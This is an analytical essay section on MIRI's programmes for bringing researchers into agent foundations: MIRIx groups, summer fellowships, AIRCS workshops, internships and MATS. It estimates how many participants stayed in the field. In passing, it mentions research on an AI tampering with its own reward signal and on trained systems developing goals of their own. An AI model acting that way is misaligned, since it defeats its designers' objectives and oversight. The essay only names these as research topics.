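Two of the 18 organizers did agent foundations research. Only Kosoy, one of the contacts in Tel Aviv, is clearly a lasting researcher. Alex Mennen, the contact in Los Angeles, published on the field's problems in 2018 while he was a summer intern at MIRI, but it is unclear whether he was still working on them three years after he started. Lasting researchers therefore make up 6% or 11% of the organizers, depending on whether Mennen is counted.

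At least three others did different AI safety research. At MIRI's 2016 colloquium series, Tom Everitt, in Canberra, presented work on how to stop an AI system from tampering with its own reward signal. He later joined DeepMind, where his research on the incentives of AI agents is theoretical enough to belong in the broad count. Vladimir Mikulik, in Oxford, co-wrote a paper with Evan Hubinger and others about machine learning systems that develop goals of their own. Tomáš Gavenčiak, in Prague, later worked with ACS, which McAleese calls interdisciplinary.

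None of the remaining 13 is among the 39 people known to have taken part in agent foundations research. Some probably did research on other subjects, including other parts of AI safety, so 13 is the most that could have left research altogether. Some may never have intended to become researchers, since a programmer worried about AI might reasonably run a reading group as a hobby.

Ordinary members almost certainly stayed less often than organizers, because someone who applies to MIRI, finds a room and persuades friends to read papers on mathematical logic is already unusually interested in the subject. The list also leaves out groups that had stopped meeting or never properly started. It doesn't include the Waterloo group or MIRIxToronto, whose organizers advertised a session on decision theory while still unsure whether to say the group existed yet.

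If Garrabrant and Kosoy were the only lasting researchers among the roughly 85 people who had attended by early 2015, the yield would be about 2%. Including Demski and Mennen would raise it to about 5%. Total attendance must be higher than 85, which would lower both figures unless some later members also stayed in the field. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Demski also count towards the yield of the research workshops.

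These figures are low, but MIRIx was also cheap. MIRI paid the expenses of people who gave their own time, whereas a single introductory workshop took 12 days of its researchers' time. MIRI never published what the programme cost, so nobody can calculate the cost per researcher who stayed in the field. Even one would probably have justified a few years of travel and food expenses, if MIRIx was the reason that person stayed.

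MIRI discontinued the programme in 2024 without giving a reason. By then, two of the three reasons for paying the groups had mostly disappeared. The last research workshop that MIRI lists was in July 2018, so there was no longer a main workshop series to invite people to, and in June 2024 MIRI parted with the team that a promising member might have hoped to join. The last list of groups is undated, so it is unclear how many were still meeting when the programme ended.

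## Summer fellowships and training programmes as ways into the field

From 2015, MIRI offered newcomers programmes that were longer than a workshop or a MIRIx meeting. It ran a summer fellowship of two to three weeks, took on interns for a few months and, from 2018, paid programmers to retrain. MIRI hired several people from these programmes, but only Scott Garrabrant clearly became a long-term agent foundations researcher. He had already visited MIRI and helped start the first MIRIx group before his fellowship.

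### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

MIRI ran the fellowship with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches people to recognize their own biases and make better decisions. The two organizations wanted to help computer scientists and mathematicians contribute to AI alignment research.

Participants spent about five days of the 16-day programme on MIRI's research. The schedule in MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) began with a four-day CFAR retreat. Participants then had a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and worked on problems together for three days, much as they would have at a research workshop. The last three days were for activities such as forecasting practice and one-to-one conversations with MIRI's researchers.

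In 2018 and 2019, at least, the fellowship was clearly a programme for agent foundations. It became more mathematical in 2018, when it ran as the AI Summer Fellows Program. The organizers' announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, said participants would get crash courses in logical uncertainty, decision theory and reflection (how a system can reason about itself). The 2019 announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, said the fellowship was meant for people interested in the problems of embedded agency.

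| Year | Dates | Applications | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7–26 July | Unknown | Probably at least 14 |
| 2016 | 16 days in June | Unknown | 14 |
| 2017 | Unknown | 50 | 20 |
| 2018 | 27 June–14 July | More than 170 | 30 |
| 2019 | 9–24 August | Unknown | Unknown |

The 2015 figure is the minimum the organizers wanted before they would go ahead. The 2018 announcement promised 20 to 24 other participants, but MIRI later counted 30 places. MIRI's six summer interns also attended, which could explain the difference.

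The fellows of 2016 included undergraduates, assistant professors and founders of start-ups. In 2018 a member of MIRI's staff interviewed the finalists. In 2019 the organizers interviewed finalists in the first half of April, then accepted, rejected or waitlisted them. Fellows paid nothing for food or lodging, but they had to stay on site and do no other work for the two weeks, which would have put off some people with jobs or young children.

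MIRI considered a shorter version of the fellowship for 2020, but the pandemic began that spring, and 2019 is the last year with any record of the programme.

MIRI said the 2015 fellowship led it to hire one full-time and two part-time researchers. The full-time researcher was Garrabrant, whom Soares called one of the "most impressive attendees" when he announced the hire. MIRI didn't name the part-timers, but they were probably among its six other paid associates that year. MIRI hired about a fifth of the fellows if there were 14, and a smaller share if there were more.

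The 2018 fellowship ended with what MIRI called a "very active blogathon". One participant argued that an AI that learns from human behaviour can't learn values that humans haven't yet learned. MIRI thought this group had got further into alignment problems than earlier ones and had started more lasting collaborations with one another and with MIRI's staff. Good posts are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of what the participants would be doing three years later.

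If the fellowships of unknown size had between 14 and 30 participants each, there were 92 to 124 fellows in total over the five years. Garrabrant is certainly a lasting researcher. The two part-timers of 2015 might be, and so might Alex Appel, who attended in 2018 as an intern and was still publishing on the subject in 2020. That makes one to four lasting researchers, or roughly 1% to 4% of fellows. The true share could easily be higher, because MIRI never published a list of fellows and this count leaves out anyone who attended and later took up the subject without mentioning the fellowship.

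### Where "relatively successful" comes from

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* calls the 2015 fellowship "relatively successful" at recruiting staff for MIRI. The phrase comes from Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, which explains a 2016 grant of $1,035,000 to CFAR. It reads less like praise in context, because Open Philanthropy was listing its doubts about the grant and wrote that CFAR had made only limited improvements in two years, "with the possible exception" of the fellowship.

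Open Philanthropy said only that it "understood" the fellowship to have been successful. It had talked to Anna Salamon of CFAR and other contacts, but it doesn't seem to have counted the recruits itself. It planned to review the grant and ask, among other things, whether the fellowship had led to new hires at MIRI.

The claim is true if one full-time researcher and two part-timers count as relative success. That seems fair for three weeks' work, because MIRI had only three full-time researchers when the fellowship began. When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it guessed that helping MIRI to recruit "might be quite valuable". But by the time it published its reasons, it had finished its sceptical review of MIRI's research and had a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was still quite unsure.

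MIRI also credited factors other than the fellowship that summer. Its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) attributed the hiring of Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász to a successful fundraiser and the summer's workshops. But MIRI already knew them both, and Bárász later put off joining until 2016.

### Workshops for computer scientists

MIRI's next recruiting programme was for programmers and computer scientists who wanted to start thinking about AI alignment. MIRI and CFAR held the first of these AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in February 2018. Participants discussed the risks from AI and when advanced AI might arrive, practised CFAR's reasoning techniques, and learned what MIRI and other research groups were doing.

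Each workshop lasted four or five days, and MIRI paid all expenses. MIRI held eight in 2018 and eight in 2019, and planned ten for 2020. At first people could attend only by invitation, and MIRI said it was looking for possible recruits with "strong engineering backgrounds". The workshops began soon after MIRI started its 2017 research push, which needed software engineers. They were not intended as a route into agent foundations, though they may have led some people there.

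The workshops helped MIRI hire. By MIRI's count, one participant from 2018 joined its staff full-time, four became interns, and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. Several more went to other AI safety organizations. The full-time recruit, Ben Weinstein-Raun, had spent two years as a software engineer at a self-driving car company. MIRI's research staff grew by about five in 2019 and one more in early 2020, so even if all six had attended the 2018 workshops, at least four of the ten prospects probably didn't join.

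By the end of 2019, MIRI said that it typically found new staff and candidates for job trials through AIRCS, and that the summer fellowship played a similar role for mathematicians. In two years, MIRI held 16 AIRCS workshops but only two summer fellowships. These numbers are more direct evidence of its priorities than its statements that agent foundations was still important.

*AIRCS Workshop*, by a rejected applicant named Arthur, gives an unusually detailed account of the selection process. Arthur did a paid two-day programming project and then flew to California for a workshop. He found it awkward that the staff encouraged him to be open about his feelings while they were considering him for an internship. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop. Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI recruiter, replied that Arthur had done well on the project, as he had expected. He added that the workshop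 had confirmed his guess that Arthur didn't know enough about AI safety to be a good fit immediately.

Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI and that she hoped participants would go into various AI safety careers. But the workshops depended on MIRI, which paid the direct costs and lent researchers to help run them. When MIRI gave up the research it had been recruiting for, CFAR lost its main reason for holding the workshops, and they didn't resume after the pandemic.

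### Internships and retraining stipends

In August 2015, MIRI had two interns helping with agent foundations. Jack Gallagher was translating some of MIRI's tools into type theory, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and Kaya Stechly was writing up results that the researchers hadn't had time to polish.

The 2018 internship was more organized. Six interns came for ten weeks, from June to August. They attended the summer fellowship, joined a workshop with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and worked on their own questions, mostly about tiling agents. Some also built on Abram Demski's work in decision theory. This was probably the most thorough training in agent foundations that MIRI ever gave a group of newcomers.

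Three more interns came later in the year. MIRI reports spending about $170,000 on all nine interns, who stayed two and a half months on average. If that was the whole cost, it spent about $19,000 per intern. MIRI said the higher pay helped it attract people with other good offers, "especially those with an engineering focus", so the pay probably helped it recruit engineers more than theorists.

Appel and Alex Mennen, both summer interns in 2018, published work on MIRI's original problems that year. Appel wrote six posts, including several on how programs with access to one another's reasoning might cooperate. In spring 2019, MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine interns and had made offers to two. That year it hired Evan Hubinger, a former intern, who planned to work on "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goals its designers trained it to have. Hubinger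 counts as someone who moved into other AI safety work, though he had written about inner alignment with Garrabrant.

The retraining stipends were less closely related to agent foundations. In June 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant so that MIRI could support programmers and other technical people while they took three to six months away from other work to prepare for careers in AI safety. There was no formal application process, and Shlegeris chose the recipients.

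MIRI made two awards in 2018, worth $54,000 in total. At that average of $27,000, the full grant would have paid for five or six people. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and researchers on responsible uses of AI. The stipend may well have had the effect Open Philanthropy hoped for, but Wainwright's new job wasn't in agent foundations.

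Open Philanthropy continued to pay for these activities through general support for MIRI. In February 2019 it recommended $2,652,500 over two years, and the planned uses included the summer fellowship, computer science workshops and internships. MIRI could divide the money between theorists and engineers as it liked.

### Programmes outside MIRI

Most later entrants to AI safety have come through programmes that cover the whole field. The best known is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers who mentor them. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made roughly 120 offers. Applicants could choose from five tracks, including theory.

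Only some of the 120 fellows are possible agent foundations researchers, because theory is only one of the tracks and agent foundations is only part of theory. MATS has about 100 mentors, so the average mentor takes one or two fellows. If Demski, a mentor in 2026, took the average number, he would have trained one or two people, a useful addition to a field of perhaps 9 to 18.

MATS selects applicants in three stages. A language model first screens out those who clearly fall short, and automated scoring then helps assess the rest. Finally, applicants choose mentors, and each mentor's team ranks the people who chose that mentor. This process favours people who already know the subject, since they are more likely to choose a suitable mentor and write convincingly about the mentor's work.

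An alumni survey analysed by MATS (2026) had 123 respondents, 106 of whom could be matched to the fourth cohort or a later one. The cohort figures imply that about 101 of the 106 had worked at an AI safety organization and 86 at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. But the accompanying summary gives the share working at AI safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more. The categories may overlap, or some figures may include past jobs, so the exact percentages aren't reliable enough to use.

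Even without this problem, the survey would make the programme look better than it is, as MATS acknowledges, because successful alumni were more likely to answer. If 60% of alumni worked in AI safety and they were twice as likely to respond as the others, the survey would find that 75% did. MATS also broke down the results by cohort instead of research track, so they don't show how many of its theorists are still doing theory.

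PIBBSS, the other large programme, runs a summer fellowship in which academics study what intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines has in common. The fellowship belongs only in the broad count, if at all, because a biologist or an economist could spend the summer there without working on any of MIRI's problems. According to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.7 million for it in May 2025, more than the $1.2 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for agent foundations researchers the same year.

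Three smaller routes are closer to agent foundations. AI Safety Camp puts volunteers into teams that work part-time on a project, which can be theoretical if someone offers to lead it. Dovetail's fellowship is specifically for agent foundations, but Dovetail has only about five people and can supervise only a few fellows at once. The ILIAD conferences bring together people who take a mathematical approach to alignment. They can help people find a collaborator or an employer, but many attendees are already researchers, so counting attendees as new entrants would be misleading.

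MIRI now trains people for work outside agent foundations. In *Announcing*, yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025) explained that MIRI's governance researchers planned an eight-week fellowship for early 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. Fellows would choose their projects from a list.

### Making researchers or finding them

People who run summer fellowships and training programmes often say that the programmes produce researchers. For agent foundations, this is true only if most people who entered the field attended a programme, wouldn't have entered without it, and stayed.

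Whether most entrants attended a programme depends on whether research workshops count. All nine people who did agent foundations research on MIRI's staff, apart from Yudkowsky, had been to a research workshop before they joined. But MIRI has named only one of the nine, Garrabrant, as a summer fellow. Three of the others had joined before the first fellowship began. Jessica Taylor, who joined just after it, had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months, and Andrew Critch had co-founded CFAR, which taught part of the fellowship.

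About eight of the 25 people known to have held positions in the field (32%) had been summer fellows or interns: Garrabrant, the two part-timers of 2015, Appel, Mennen, and three interns from 2015. This figure is somewhat circular, since Mennen and the three interns are among the 25 only because they were interns. Without them, the share is four out of 21, or 19%. Some of the remaining 17 may have attended a fellowship that nobody recorded, but there is little evidence that most of them did.

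The second requirement is harder to meet. Garrabrant already knew MIRI well and was finishing a doctorate in mathematics. Appel had attended a MIRI workshop more than a year before the internship. MIRI's staff interviewed finalists for the summer fellowship, and people already working on the problems presumably did well. If organizers choose people likely to become researchers anyway, the programme's alumni will have impressive careers even if the teaching adds nothing.

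MIRI gave some support to both views. It said the fellowship had been useful for "identifying future MIRI hires", which sounds like finding people. But it said the main purpose was to develop new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions, and it also offered an intensive course on its research. Both views could be true, because a mathematician may already care about AI safety and still need help learning which questions are open.

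Arthur's experience is evidence that selection mattered. He was an able programmer but knew little about AI safety, which Shlegeris gave as the reason for turning him down. The job was for an engineer, so his rejection doesn't show how MIRI chose theorists. If anything, prior knowledge probably mattered more in agent foundations, where new researchers had to choose problems without much supervision.

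Shlegeris also said it had seemed worth getting Arthur "more involved in all this stuff". Early contact seems to have changed some careers. MIRI wrote that attending a workshop had eventually led Weinstein-Raun to take a job at MIRI. Partly because of comments by the physicist Max Tegmark, Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's workshops had played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI and other technologies. In the MATS survey, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skills.

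These people may be right about what changed their lives, but it is hard for anyone to know what they would have done otherwise. Respondents to the MATS survey also gave reasons that have little to do with learning: 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A good reference might determine whether someone gets a first grant, which could matter a great deal in a field with so few employers. But a good reference is not evidence that the programme taught the person to do research.

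None of these examples involves someone who entered agent foundations because of a fellowship. Weinstein-Raun was an engineer, the Future of Life Institute isn't a mathematics group, and most MATS fellows do other kinds of research. The examples make it plausible that a few weeks with the right people can redirect a career, but they don't show how often this happened in a field where newcomers needed unusual mathematical ability and had very few jobs open to them.

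Garrabrant stayed in the field for more than eight years, and Appel continued for at least three years after the first workshop. Hubinger and Wainwright went into other work. James Payor moved in the opposite direction. MIRI hired him in 2018, when it was recruiting mainly for the research push, and by 2025 he was publishing on tiling agents. MIRI doesn't say whether he had come through one of its programmes.

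The evidence is therefore more consistent with the programmes finding researchers than with creating them, at least for the people who stayed longest. The programmes gave MIRI a few weeks to judge whether someone could do the research, and they may have persuaded people who were already interested to commit. That is valuable if a good candidate would otherwise have taken a job at a bank. But it gives a donor less reason to expect that doubling the number of places would double the number of researchers, because the additional fellows might be less committed to begin with.

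### What a fair test would need

The most practical way to test whether a fellowship brings people into the field is to compare applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed a place. The two groups should be very similar, so if many more of the first group are in the field three years later, the fellowship probably made a difference. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would be much less informative, since some of those rejected never had a realistic chance.

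MIRI had enough applicants to compare those it accepted with those it narrowly rejected. It turned away about 140 people in 2018 and kept a waiting list in 2019. For the comparison, it would have needed to save the interviewers' rankings, record how much each applicant already knew about agent foundations, and find out what everyone was doing in 2021 or 2022, including people who didn't answer emails. Near misses who went to an AIRCS workshop instead would need to be analysed separately, because they had received much of the same encouragement as those accepted.

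The harder problem is sample size. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, assuming that 2% of near misses become lasting researchers.

| Fellows who become lasting researchers | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 590 |
| 10% | About 140 |
| 20% | About 50 |

The five summer fellowships had at most about 124 participants in total, and only some of them were close to the cut-off. A fellowship that raised a person's chance of staying from 2% to 5% would have been well worth running, but with so few people MIRI could only have detected an enormous effect.

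A larger programme could do better by measuring a more common outcome, such as whether people spent at least six months on agent foundations afterwards. It could also ask applicants, before telling them the decision, what they would do if they didn't get in. Open Philanthropy planned a similar question in 2016, about how likely people were to have attended CFAR's workshops without its scholarships. Answers given in advance are still guesses, but nobody can adjust them later to fit a successful career.

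MATS is in the best position to try. For the 2026 programme, each mentor's team ranked its applicants, made offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. A single year probably has too few theory applicants, so MATS would have to combine lists from several years. It could not count the first lasting researchers from the 2026 group until 2029.
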